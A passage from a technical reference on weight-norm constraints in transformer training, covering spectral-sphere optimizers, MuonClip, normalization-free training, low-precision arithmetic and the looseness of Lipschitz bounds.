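Here O is Muon's update direction and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The remaining update is perpendicular to W, so by Pythagoras's theorem each step adds only its squared length to the squared norm. If the norm starts near zero, 10,000 steps of length 1 could raise it to 10,000 under plain Muon, but only to about 100 under MuonGS.

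In long runs, MuonGS reached lower perplexity than MuonH, a version of Muon that fixes the Frobenius norm. Glentis and colleagues estimate that MuonH would have needed up to 15% more tokens to match MuonGS. Fixing the norm can thus make long training somewhat less efficient, even though it helps compared with no control.

### The Spectral Sphere Optimizer

The Spectral Sphere Optimizer, introduced in January 2026, is closer to the caps in the Lipschitz transformers because it controls the spectral norm directly. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* fixes the spectral norm of each hidden matrix at

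R = c · √(d_out/d_in),

which is the same as fixing its RMS-to-RMS norm at c. At each step, the optimizer does the following:

1. Find the matrix's largest singular value and its output and input directions, u and v.
2. Rescale the matrix so that its spectral norm is exactly R.
3. Choose the update direction msign(M + λuvᵀ), where M is the normalized momentum. The number λ is set so that the update has no component along uvᵀ, which means that to first order it leaves the spectral norm unchanged.
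4. Subtract this direction from the weights, multiplied by R and the learning rate.

The component along uvᵀ never decreases as λ increases, so the optimizer can find the right λ by bisection. A simpler version, MuonSphere, sets λ to zero. It takes ordinary Muon steps and rescales each matrix to norm R, much like spectral normalization.

The main test trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. AdamW finished with a validation loss of 2.588. Muon reached that loss in 12% fewer steps, and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer in 19% fewer. All three used a learning rate tuned for AdamW, which probably understates the advantage of the other two. Average accuracy on eight language tasks was 54.8% with AdamW, 55.3% with Muon, 56.2% with MuonSphere and 56.4% with the Spectral Sphere Optimizer. The comparison between Muon and MuonSphere comes closest to isolating the effect of the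 weight constraint, which raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

The Spectral Sphere Optimizer needed fewer steps than Muon to reach AdamW's final loss, but slightly more time. Each of its steps took about 11% longer than a Muon step, mostly because of the search for λ. Based on the step counts and step times, Muon reached AdamW's final loss in about 10% less time than AdamW, and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer in about 8% less. A MuonSphere step took only 1% longer than a Muon step.

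Among the values tested for the fixed norm c, a moderate one of about 2 gave the lowest loss, whereas the Lipschitz transformer needed a ceiling of 16 to match its baseline. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model keeps both QK norm and RMSNorm, a version of layer norm that divides by the RMS norm without subtracting the mean. The paper says that its method strictly bounds the size of activations, and does not claim a Lipschitz bound for the network.

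### Fixed row lengths and orthogonal rows

Hu and colleagues tested constraints of varying strictness in models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, trained on C4, another collection of web text. They divided each weight matrix into blocks of rows and required the rows within a block to be perpendicular. Each row also had a learned scale, called a gain. With a block size of 1, no two rows have to be perpendicular, so the method only separates each row's direction from its length.

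The table compares two block sizes with MuonH and with ordinary Muon. The losses are averages over three random seeds.

| Parameters | Tokens | Muon | MuonH | Block size 1 | Block size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 14.4B | 2.475 | 2.469 | 2.462 | 2.467 |
| 360M | 55.4B | 2.372 | 2.362 | 2.356 | 2.360 |
| 1.3B | 50.9B | 2.197 | 2.191 | 2.184 | 2.186 |
| 3.1B | 125.4B | 2.036 | 2.031 | 2.024 | 2.025 |

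Both MuonH and block size 1 reach slightly lower perplexity than Muon at every scale, by about 0.5% to 1.8%. The Muon runs already used tuned weight decay, so the comparison is between looser and tighter control of the weights.

Block size 1 does not impose a cap, because the learned gains can grow. A version without gains fixes every row's length, so it better indicates how a strict limit affects accuracy. At 360 million parameters, this version still beat Muon, with a loss of 2.468 after 14.4 billion tokens and 2.365 after 55.4 billion. Adding the gains roughly doubled the improvement over Muon.

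Stricter constraints increased the loss more. With blocks of 1,024 rows, it rose from 2.462 to 2.617 at 360 million parameters and from 2.184 to 2.241 at 1.3 billion. Requiring all the rows of a square matrix to be perpendicular and of length 1 removes about half of its degrees of freedom, and a single gain per row restores few of them. Thinking Machines' manifold Muon also did worse than block size 1 in every test. Similarly, in the small image classifiers, forcing all singular values to be equal reduced accuracy more than capping only the large ones.

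Hu and colleagues also tested the claim in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* that attention layers and MLPs benefit from different constraints. They took a model with block size 1 throughout and changed one type of layer at a time. Making rows perpendicular in blocks of 32 in the attention layers raised the loss by 0.003, and using DGram in the MLPs raised it by 0.013. Neither constraint helped where the earlier paper recommended it, although Hu and colleagues used larger models and applied the constraints to blocks instead of whole matrices.

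### Why normalization makes weight limits cheaper

All the language models in these later experiments keep RMSNorm, and none of the three papers claims a Lipschitz bound for a whole network. The results show that individual matrices can be limited without raising the loss of an otherwise ordinary transformer, but not that a transformer without normalization can meet a small overall bound with little increase in loss.

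Normalization can undo changes of scale, which makes a weight limit less restrictive. If a query matrix doubles in size, QK norm scales the queries back to their usual length and the attention scores stay the same, so a limit on that matrix's overall size hardly restricts what the model can compute. In the Lipschitz transformers, nothing undoes such changes, so halving both the query and key matrices cuts every attention score to a quarter.

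Hu and colleagues' results may show the same effect. When they replaced block size 1 with MuonH in one type of layer at a time, the loss rose by 0.0075 for attention but only 0.0014 for the MLPs. Their language models normalize the inputs to attention, but they don't mention QK norm. Without it, the size of the query and key matrices would still affect the attention scores, which may be why holding that size fixed raised the loss more there.

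## Training without layer norm, QK norm or logit softcapping

The transformers with weight caps trained stably without layer norm, QK norm or logit softcapping, while the same architecture without the caps diverged. Weight caps can replace these stabilizers because they limit the same quantities, though they act on the weights instead of the activations.

### What each stabilizer prevents

Layer norm stops activations from changing scale as they pass through the network. Without it, a block that receives larger inputs usually produces larger outputs, which the residual connection adds to the running total that the next block receives. If each of 24 residual connections enlarged the total by 50%, activations would grow by a factor of nearly 17,000. Most current transformers normalize each block's input, so the amount a block adds doesn't depend on the size of the total, and the total can still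 grow, but by addition instead of multiplication.

QK norm controls the size of attention scores. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it quadruples if both double in size. Large scores can concentrate attention on one token. If the top score exceeds each of 999 others by 10, softmax gives that token at least 96% of the weight. If it exceeds them by 20, the other tokens together get about two millionths. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can rise steadily during training, often almost linearly, until attention is too concentrated and the gradients spike. The simplest form of QK norm, as defined in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), limits the scores by dividing each query and key by its own RMS norm within the attention head.

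Logit softcapping limits the size of the model's output scores, called logits. Training pushes logits up because larger ones can lower the loss without changing which token ranks highest. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one has a logit of 2 and the other a logit of 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits keeps the ranking the same but lowers the loss to 0.018.

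Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove a general version. Let h be the vector that enters the output matrix, p the probability of the correct token, and m > 0 the gap between that token's logit and the next highest. To first order, a gradient step of size η on h increases its squared length by at least 2η(1 − p)m. A final layer norm removes this effect, because rescaling h then leaves the logits unchanged. Softcapping weakens it, because raising an already large logit hardly changes the loss. With a cap of c = 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 100 becomes 29.9.

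### How a weight ceiling limits the same quantities

Consider one attention head with weight ceiling σ, whose input vectors have RMS norm at most a.

1. The query matrix enlarges a vector by at most a factor of σ, so every query has norm at most σa.
2. Every key has norm at most σa for the same reason.
3. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by their dimension d, is no larger than the product of their RMS norms. Every score therefore lies between −σ²a² and σ²a².

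In the first block a is 1, so scores cannot exceed 1 when the ceiling is 1, 64 when it is 8, or 256 when it is 16. These limits hold throughout training. In the earlier example, 10,000 steps of plain Muon without weight decay could produce a norm of 200, which would allow scores of up to 40,000.

At ceiling 1, the weighted-average residual connections also keep every token's vector at norm 1 or less, which makes layer norm unnecessary. Softcapping limits each logit separately, whereas a final logit scale of 8 only limits the RMS norm of all the logits to 8. A single logit among 50,000 could in theory reach about 1,800 if all the others were zero.

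Above ceiling 1, the limits on attention scores loosen quickly with depth. At ceiling 8, the inputs to the second attention block can have norm 6.1, which allows scores of about 2,400. By the twelfth block, the limit is about 10^19. QK norm, by contrast, gives the same limit at every depth. The weight ceiling therefore guarantees small scores at ceiling 1, but not at 8 or 16. The models at those higher ceilings were stable in experiments, but that depended on their activations staying far below what the weights allowed.

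### The uncapped run and the largest activations

To check whether the caps kept training stable, Newhouse and colleagues trained the rebuilt architecture without them, and it diverged. This result fits the argument in Qi and colleagues' LipsFormer paper that Lipschitz continuity matters more for stable training than layer norm or a gradual increase in the learning rate.

The comparison between the capped and uncapped models is good evidence that the caps stabilized this recipe, but it is less informative about whether removing the stabilizers caused the uncapped model's instability. That model lacks all three stabilizers, and it also differs from the speedrun baseline in its residual connections, attention scaling and nonlinearity. Any of these changes, or a combination, could have made it unstable. Restoring the stabilizers one at a time would have helped to identify the cause.

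A lower learning rate might also have prevented the divergence, but Newhouse and colleagues report only one outcome for the uncapped model and no sweep over learning rates.

They also recorded the largest single activation entry in each trained model over a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | 1,464 |
| Ceiling 8, soft cap | 292 |
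| Ceiling 16, spectral normalization | 160 |
| Ceiling 8, spectral normalization | 103 |
| Ceiling 8, hard cap | 71 |
| LipsFormer | 61 |
| Ceiling 1, spectral normalization | 14 |
| Same architecture, no caps | diverged |

In their discussion, Newhouse and colleagues give a range of 50 to 110 for their transformers, but only two of the five constrained models fall within it.

The entry of 14 at ceiling 1 is consistent with a maximum RMS norm of 1, since one entry can be much larger than the root mean square. For example, a vector with one entry of 14 and 195 zeros has RMS norm 1.

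The speedrun baseline's largest activation entry was over 900 times as large as the ceiling-16 model's, but the caps probably explain only a small part of that difference. The Modula baseline also had no caps, and its largest entry was 100 times smaller than the speedrun's. One likely reason is the speedrun's ReLU² nonlinearity, which squares positive numbers. If the largest entry was an output of ReLU², the input was only 385. The ceiling-8 models' largest entries were smaller than the Modula baseline's by a further factor of 5 to 21.

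Newhouse and colleagues trained LipsFormer using Muon with a weight decay of 0.1, which by itself limits weight norms to roughly 10. LipsFormer's low figure is therefore weak evidence that caps are unnecessary for small activations.

The maximums also don't follow the ceilings closely. The soft-capped model at ceiling 8 had a larger maximum than the model at ceiling 16. Each maximum comes from a single batch, so one unusual token can determine it.

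The speedrun baseline trained well with large activations, so they are not in themselves a sign of failure. Normalization rescales vectors before they enter a block, so large values elsewhere do less harm. Large activations matter more in number formats with a limited range.

All of this evidence comes from models with 145 million parameters that trained for 5 to 10 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Newhouse and colleagues leave open whether larger models would remain stable.

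### MuonClip in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI had to deal with growing attention scores at a much larger scale. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. The company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, a variant of Muon, and had no loss spikes.

Moonshot's Kimi team found softcapping and QK norm inadequate. Softcapping can also be applied to attention scores, but it squashes a score only after the model has computed it, so the queries and keys can keep growing. QK norm needs the full key vectors, which some memory-saving forms of attention never compute during inference.

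MuonClip adds a step called QK-Clip after each Muon update. If the largest attention score, S_max, exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies the query and key matrices by

√(τ/S_max).

If the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, both matrices shrink by half, which brings the score down to 100. According to the reading notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the team applied this to each attention head separately so that a head with large scores would not affect the others.

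QK-Clip acts only when the model produces attention scores above a threshold, whereas a weight ceiling applies even when all the scores are small. QK-Clip therefore intervenes less, but it doesn't guarantee that scores on new inputs will stay below the threshold. It also leaves the value, output and MLP matrices unchanged, so it can replace QK norm but not layer norm.

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that enforcing a Lipschitz bound could prevent loss spikes more directly at the scale of Kimi K2, but their experiments were too small to establish this. Kimi K2 has nearly 7,000 times as many parameters as their largest model and was trained on more than 5,000 times as many tokens.

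Some attention heads also seem to need large scores. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, the largest score stayed within 1% of its original value, so clipping was unnecessary. A threshold of 100 would have shrunk the scores of about 27 heads that use large scores to act as attention sinks, directing most of their attention to a few fixed tokens, often the first. A model at ceiling 1 cannot form such heads, because its scores are too small.

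### Weight growth outside attention

*Musec* (September 2026) tested whether controlling only the query and key matrices is enough. It compared plain Muon, MuonClip, SPECTRA and its own optimizer, Musec, on models with 491 million to 1.63 billion parameters. Musec limits the large singular values of each update in nearly the same way as SPECTRA.

At low learning rates, all four methods reached similar losses. At the highest rates, plain Muon failed to converge at every model size. MuonClip failed at the two smaller sizes and finished with a much higher loss at the largest. Musec and SPECTRA stayed stable throughout.

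The weight norms may explain this. Under plain Muon, spectral norms grew in both the attention matrices and the MLPs, reaching 300 to 400 at a learning rate of 0.2, while Musec and SPECTRA kept them small. MuonClip partly restrained the norms of the query and key matrices, but norms elsewhere remained high and the loss oscillated.

These results support controlling all the weight matrices, as the Lipschitz transformers do, but part of the added stability could come from smaller steps. In Musec's basic algorithm, an update has norm at most ηD, where η is the learning rate and D is the clipping threshold. The tested thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 1. At 0.05, a learning rate of 0.8 gives steps of norm 0.04 or less, compared with about 0.8 under Muon.

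The norms of 300 to 400 are also surprisingly high. Every method used weight decay of at least 0.096, which should limit the norm under Muon to about 10 if the decay works as derived earlier. The training code must therefore apply the decay or scale the updates differently than the derivation assumes.

Plain Muon still trained at a learning rate of 0.2 despite these norms, though it ended with a higher loss. All of these models kept RMSNorm, which prevents large outputs from one block from becoming equally large inputs to the next. The Lipschitz transformers lack this protection, so uncapped weight growth is probably more dangerous for them.

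### Training without normalization or caps

The weight caps were enough to keep training stable at 145 million parameters, but they are not always necessary. In other work from 2026, several groups trained transformers without standard normalization or weight caps, usually with some loss of accuracy.

In the simplest example, *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) trained GPT-2 models on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. The models had 125 million parameters, close to the size of Newhouse and colleagues' model. Removing every layer norm without replacing it raised perplexity from 2.71 to 3.22 with GELU, and from 2.77 to 2.99 with ReLU. Most of the variation in the early MLPs' activations was limited to a few directions with GELU but spread across many more with ReLU. Newhouse and colleagues used GELU, which may have made their uncapped model harder to train.

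Jha and Reagen also tested spectral normalization in the MLPs of a model without layer norm. The model used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It already trained without a weight constraint, but adding this one lowered its perplexity from 3.08 to 3.00.

TaperNorm, a method developed by Kanavalau and colleagues, starts training with ordinary RMSNorm and gradually replaces it with a fixed scaling that does not depend on the size of each token's vector. When they removed the final normalization as well, the logits grew rapidly, as expected from their theory. An extra loss term that penalized departures from a target scale largely stopped this growth. With that term, models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories finished with losses 0.8% to 1.8% above the normalized baseline. Unlike the Lipschitz transformers, these models had normalization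 early in training.

Another approach replaces layer norm with a function that squashes each activation separately. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) computes γ · tanh(αx) + β, where α, β and γ are learned. Dynamic Erf (Derf) uses the error function, a similar S-shaped curve that flattens out sooner. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) tested both in billion-parameter models, trained for 1,000 steps on about a billion tokens. The Muon runs used no weight decay, so nothing capped the weights. The table shows validation loss, averaged over three seeds.

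| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

None of these runs diverged. With DyT, Muon kept its advantage over AdamW and finished with a loss 0.22 above that of RMSNorm. With Derf, the gap under Muon was 0.97, which Abouzeid traced to weight growth. In the last layer, MLP weight norms were 2.2 times as large under Muon as under AdamW, and the inputs to Derf were so large that 83% of its outputs were near their limits, compared with 10% under AdamW. Inputs of very different sizes then produced almost the same output. Lowering the starting value of α from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the loss to 3.511, but adding weight decay did not help. Uncapped weights can therefore raise the loss without making training diverge.

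DyT can be unstable, even with AdamW. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) compared it with layer norm in models of 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters. In the smallest model, DyT's loss was 27% lower than layer norm's with a million training tokens, where DyT reduced overfitting, but 19% higher with 118 million. In a small model based on the Llama architecture, two of six DyT runs got stuck near their starting loss. Verma attributes this to Llama's MLPs, which multiply two sets of activations together and can push DyT into its flat range.

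DyT could also help with Lipschitz bounds. Unlike layer norm, it has a moderate maximum slope, the size of α times the largest γ. If training kept α and γ at or below 1 and β at zero, a DyT layer before each block would have a Lipschitz bound of 1 and would limit the block's inputs to norm 1 at any depth. As calculated earlier, holding activations at norm 1 would reduce the estimated bound at ceiling 8 to about 10^33. Newhouse and colleagues did not test this combination.

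## Low-precision arithmetic

Small activations are easier to store in 8 or 4 bits, which could make a model more efficient to train and run. Newhouse and colleagues raised this possibility for their constrained transformers but did not measure a benefit. Low precision weakens the Lipschitz bound because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

### What outliers do to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

The common FP8 (8-bit) format E4M3 represents positive values from about 0.002 to 448. To fit larger numbers into that range, software divides a group of them by a shared scale factor before converting them. A single outlier then sets the scale for the whole group, so the smallest values can round to zero.

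The largest activation entry recorded in the ceiling-16 model, 160, fits into E4M3 without scaling. The speedrun baseline's largest entry, 148,480, exceeds even the limit of 65,504 in the 16-bit format FP16. Reducing it to E4M3's maximum of 448 means dividing the whole group by about 331. Values with an original magnitude below about 0.32 then round to zero, compared with about 0.001 without scaling. If the other values follow a bell curve with an RMS of 1, about a quarter of them round to zero.

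Four-bit formats cover a much narrower range of values. The E2M1 format can store only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so when the largest value in a group is scaled to 6, any value smaller than 1/24 of it rounds to zero. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a maximum of 160 would round everything below about 6.7 to zero. NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia's recent chips support, therefore gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only the other 15 numbers in its block.

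With a weight ceiling of 1, the caps guarantee that activations fit within the range of E4M3, an 8-bit floating-point format with a maximum value of 448. A vector of d entries with RMS norm at most 1 has no entry larger than √d in magnitude, and √d stays below 448 for any d up to about 200,000. Higher ceilings give no useful guarantee.

### Precision in the 2025 runs

Newhouse and colleagues used FP8 for the matrix multiplications in the attention and MLP layers of their 145-million-parameter models. They ran the weight caps in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two to three significant digits, which slightly improved performance. They trained the small image classifiers in float32, the standard 32-bit format, and got comparable results with bfloat16.

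The constrained transformers can therefore train with 8-bit multiplications. But Newhouse and colleagues report no matching 16-bit runs, so it is unknown how FP8 affects accuracy or whether the caps made FP8 work any better. They leave for future work the question of whether small activations help low-precision training and inference.

### A 10% overshoot

In these runs, spectral normalization let weight norms exceed the ceiling by around 10% because it stopped after only two rounds of power iteration. This error would occur even in exact arithmetic.

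With a norm ceiling of 1, the overshoot has little absolute effect on the bound but could push it above the advertised 10. If every matrix has norm 1.1, the corrected MLP formula gives a bound of about 11, compared with 10.4 from the published formula.

With a ceiling of 16, the same overshoot raises the norms to 17.6 and the estimated bound from 10^274 to 10^296. The bound grows this much because the errors compound from block to block. The twelfth attention block's bound alone becomes about 2,000 times larger.

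A bound calculated from the finished weights can account for the overshoot, but only if the calculation does not underestimate the norms. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so it can't be used in a proof unless the remaining error is accounted for. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. This method repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the singular values, then takes the Frobenius norm of the result and the root that undoes the squaring.

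A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3 and a Frobenius norm of 3.04. One step of Gram iteration changes the singular values to 9 and 0.25, and the square root of the new Frobenius norm is 3.0006. Power iteration on the same matrix, started from an equal mix of the two directions, gives estimates of 2.15 and then 2.999. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks its rounding error, so the result is never below the true spectral norm.

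### Rounding has no Lipschitz bound

Rounding is a step function. Between 1 and 2, the 8-bit format E4M3 can store only multiples of 1/8, so 1.0624 rounds to 1 and 1.0626 rounds to 1.125. The inputs differ by 0.0002 and the outputs by 0.125, which is 625 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs get closer to the step, so rounding has no finite Lipschitz bound. The proof of the transformers' Lipschitz bound therefore applies to a model that computes with exact real numbers, and doesn't directly cover the model that runs on a GPU.

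One solution is to bound the rounding error separately. If the computed output never differs from the exact output by more than ε, two inputs x₁ and x₂ give computed outputs that differ by at most

K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + 2ε.

Murray bounds the rounding error for networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU. The theory excludes smooth functions like tanh, so it does not cover transformers with GELU and softmax.

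To find out whether rounding matters in practice, Murray tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which computes its Lipschitz bounds in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network's arithmetic is also exact. Murray searched three image classifiers for pairs of inputs that received different labels even though the certifier had guaranteed the same label.

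| Precision of the classifier | Distances at which a guarantee failed |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float16 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |

Murray found no failures among real test images in float32 at the distances usually used to certify these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3. FP8 could be worse, because the relative rounding error of its E4M3 format is 128 times that of float16. If the distances at which failures occur grew in proportion, they would be roughly 0.05 to 1.2. This is only an extrapolation, since Murray did not test FP8, and FP8 hardware usually adds up the products in higher precision.

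Murray deliberately enlarged the rounding errors in a digit classifier by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In float32, the large intermediate values magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The classifier still classified 98.33% of digits correctly, but Murray found false guarantees for 24 of the 9,549 test images that the certifier approved at a distance of 0.3.

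Low precision can also make the calculated bound wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* describes an earlier certifier that returned a bound of 0 for a network with tiny weights, when a safe bound was about 7 × 10^−12. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already found that floating-point errors invalidate several other kinds of robustness guarantee. Bounds can also be too large to store. The reported 10^264 is far too large for float32 but fits in float64, which can store numbers up to about 10^308. The estimated 10^324 for a ceiling-8 model with 48 residual connections would not fit in float64 either, so the calculation would have to use logarithms.

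### Setting FP8 scales from weight norms

A more modest use of a spectral bound is to choose the scale factor for attention scores in low-precision training. The usual method, delayed scaling, sets the scale from the largest scores in recent steps, typically the last 16. This fails when the weights change suddenly or there is no history yet. In *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, Emadi (2026) loaded four pretrained models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores overflowed in every layer on the first pass. Measuring the current scores first would avoid this, but fast attention software saves memory by never storing the full table of scores.

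Emadi instead calculates a limit from the weights. If normalization gives each token's vector a Euclidean length of √d, no attention score can exceed

B = ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖ · d/√d_h,

where d is the model's width, d_h is the dimension of a head, and the double bars stand for the spectral norm. This is at least as tight as multiplying the two matrices' norms separately, because the directions that one matrix stretches most need not match those of the other. (Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode position. For them, only the looser bound from the separate norms has a full proof.)

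The worst case is far too pessimistic to use directly. In Llama-2-13B, the average layer has a spectral norm of 198, which gives a limit of about 90,000. Reaching it would require both tokens to align with the directions that the weights amplify most. Emadi therefore multiplies B by a factor α, chosen so that the probability of any overflow is at most one in a million if token directions are random. For the four models, α is between 0.02 and 0.08.

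Real token directions are not random. In Mistral-7B, another of the four models, their overlap with the key matrix's directions was about 1.5 times what the theory assumes, and 3.7 times in the first layer. Even so, the scale was much too conservative. Emadi fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on science and mathematics questions with three ways of setting the scale.

| Method | α | Share of FP8 range used | Overflows | Test accuracy |
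|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed scaling | none | 70.8% | 219 | 32.6% |
| Spectral bound | 0.03 | 0.5% | 0 | 28.7% |
| Spectral bound, calibrated | 0.00046 | 34.9% | 0 | 32.7% |

The calibrated version measured the actual scores for 100 steps and then fixed α. This reduced the limit to about 1/2,200 of the worst case, or roughly 41 in the average layer. It recovered the lost accuracy, but the probabilistic guarantee no longer applies because the new α relies on later scores resembling those in the first 100 steps. The accuracy figures come from fine-tuning on only 295 examples, so they give a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost when the scale is too cautious.

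The Lipschitz transformers could use their weight ceilings in the same way. With a ceiling of 1, their attention scores always fit into E4M3. With a ceiling of 8, the limit on the scores exceeds 448, the largest E4M3 value, in the second attention block and keeps growing in later blocks, so a scale based on the worst case would soon waste most of the range.

### Outliers in FP8 and FP4 pretraining

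*S2D* (2026) gives the most direct support for controlling weight norms. It attributes activation outliers to uncontrolled growth in the weights' spectral norms and reports large outliers under both AdamW and Muon. Its remedy, selective spectral decay, substantially reduced outliers in already trained models and improved their performance with 4-bit weights and activations.

Other methods reduce outliers without capping the weights. *TWEO* (2025) adds a loss term that penalizes extreme activations, which lowered the largest activations from over 10,000 to below 20. With this term, models trained in FP8 performed about as well as those trained in bfloat16, in a setting where standard FP8 training collapsed. Training throughput rose by 36%.

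QK norm is another remedy. The Lipschitz transformers omit it, but developers have used it at a much larger scale. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), from the Ling team at Inclusion AI, describes training models of up to a trillion parameters in FP8. In early experiments, severe outliers appeared in the layer that produces queries, keys and values, and grew with depth. Adding QK norm suppressed them and reduced rounding errors in all the FP8 parts of the network. The team also gave each block of 128 activations its own scale. Over 900 billion tokens, the trillion-parameter model's loss stayed within 0.25% of a bfloat16 run. FP8 training therefore does not require weight caps, at least in a model that keeps normalization.

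Outliers remain a problem in 4-bit training. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked them in several models and traced many to two sources:

- **Softmax.** Attention weights must sum to one, so a model can ignore a token only by giving it a much lower score than the others. This pushes scores apart, and the largest grew from 4 to 10 during training. A ceiling of 1 rules out such scores.
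- **Gated MLPs.** Many current models multiply two sets of activations together. As the two weight matrices become aligned, the output grows with the square of the input. The GELU in the Lipschitz transformers grows only in proportion to its input.

Dong and colleagues found outliers in models including Qwen3, which uses QK norm, so QK norm does not remove every outlier. Early in training, the outliers moved between channels (positions in the activation vector), but later they settled in a few fixed ones, so Dong and colleagues corrected the rounding errors in only those channels. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, their full recipe reduced the loss gap between 4-bit and bfloat16 training from 0.94% to about 0.6%, but training took 8.6% longer than with the standard 4-bit recipe.

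*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) attributes most of the dominant outliers to another cause, a mean offset that all tokens share, and finds that subtracting it makes 4-bit training stable. A weight cap limits the size of this offset but does not remove it.

*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) is the closest test of whether constrained weights help in low precision. It studies nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weights and hidden vectors at length 1. Models with up to 30 billion parameters trained stably in NVFP4 without the special corrections that standard transformers often need. However, nGPT relies on normalization, and the paper gives no Lipschitz bound.

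The benefit arose when the network added up thousands of products to compute each output. In a comparison at 3.6 billion parameters, rounding added about the same relative error to individual weights and activations in nGPT as in a standard GPT. But the products in nGPT had a slight positive correlation, about 0.0013 compared with 0.00009 in GPT, so the true signal built up in the sum while the rounding errors largely cancelled. For a sum of D products with correlation ρ, the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of about 1 + Dρ. With D = 4,096, this factor is 6.4 for nGPT and 1.4 for GPT, which accounts for most of the measured 5.5-fold advantage.

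Small maximum activations may therefore be a poor guide to how well a constrained model handles 4-bit arithmetic, especially when each block has its own scale. The correlation between products could matter more, but Newhouse and colleagues did not measure it in their transformers.

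## How far the bound lies above actual behaviour

A Lipschitz bound can exceed a model's sensitivity on real text for two reasons. The proof may be loose, making the bound larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The true constant may also come from an extreme input that no real text resembles. A tighter proof can close the first gap but not the second, because a bound that holds for every input has to cover the extreme ones.

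The earlier example of attention with three tokens shows the second gap. With tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the output for the token at 0 has a slope of 6,667. If that token is moved to 0.1, the token at 100 receives 99.995% of its attention weight and the slope falls to about 0.46. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 6,667, although attention is this steep only in a narrow region around 0.

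Newhouse and colleagues measured neither gap for their transformers, but arithmetic shows that a slope of 10^264 could persist only over tiny distances. If the final logit scale is 8, the logits at ceiling 16 cannot exceed an RMS norm of about 1.5 × 10^22, so two outputs cannot differ by more than about 3 × 10^22. This limit is stricter than the Lipschitz bound for any two inputs more than about 3 × 10^−242 apart.

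The training run also suggests that the slope on the training text was far below 10^264. Gradients reach the early layers by passing backwards through the whole network, and both bfloat16 and float32 overflow above about 3 × 10^38. A slope anywhere near 10^264 would almost certainly have made the gradients overflow, but training finished normally.

### Taking the estimate of 10^274 apart

The two-pass calculation gave an estimated bound of 10^274 with every matrix exactly at the ceiling of 16. The breakdown below and the other estimates in this section are unpublished calculations made for this reference under the same assumptions.

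| Source | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Growth of the worst-case activations, squared in attention | 221 |
| Weight norms in the 12 attention blocks | 41 |
| Weight norms in the 12 MLPs | 12 |
| Total | 274 |

Each attention block multiplies the bound by about 16⁴a²/24, where a is the largest possible norm of the block's input. In the first attention block a is 1, so the factor is about 2,731, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. Because a can grow by a factor of 47 with each pair of blocks, the factor can be 3.3 orders of magnitude larger in the second attention block than in the first, and 36.8 orders larger in the twelfth.

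The largest activation entry that Newhouse and colleagues recorded in this model on real text was 160. A vector's RMS norm never exceeds its largest entry, so every recorded vector had a norm of at most 160, while the calculation allows norms of up to 10^20. The next table shows the estimate when observed or hypothetical sizes replace the worst-case ones.

| Assumption about activations | Estimate |
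|---|---|
| Worst case allowed by the weights | 10^274 |
| Norm 160 at the input to every attention block | 10^106 |
| Norm 160, or the proved limit where that is smaller | 10^101 |
| Norm 160 for the queries, keys and values themselves | 10^77 |
| Norm 1 at the input to every attention block | 10^53 |

The fourth row applies only if the recorded maximum covers queries, keys and values. The other rows assume these can be 16 times as large as the block's input.

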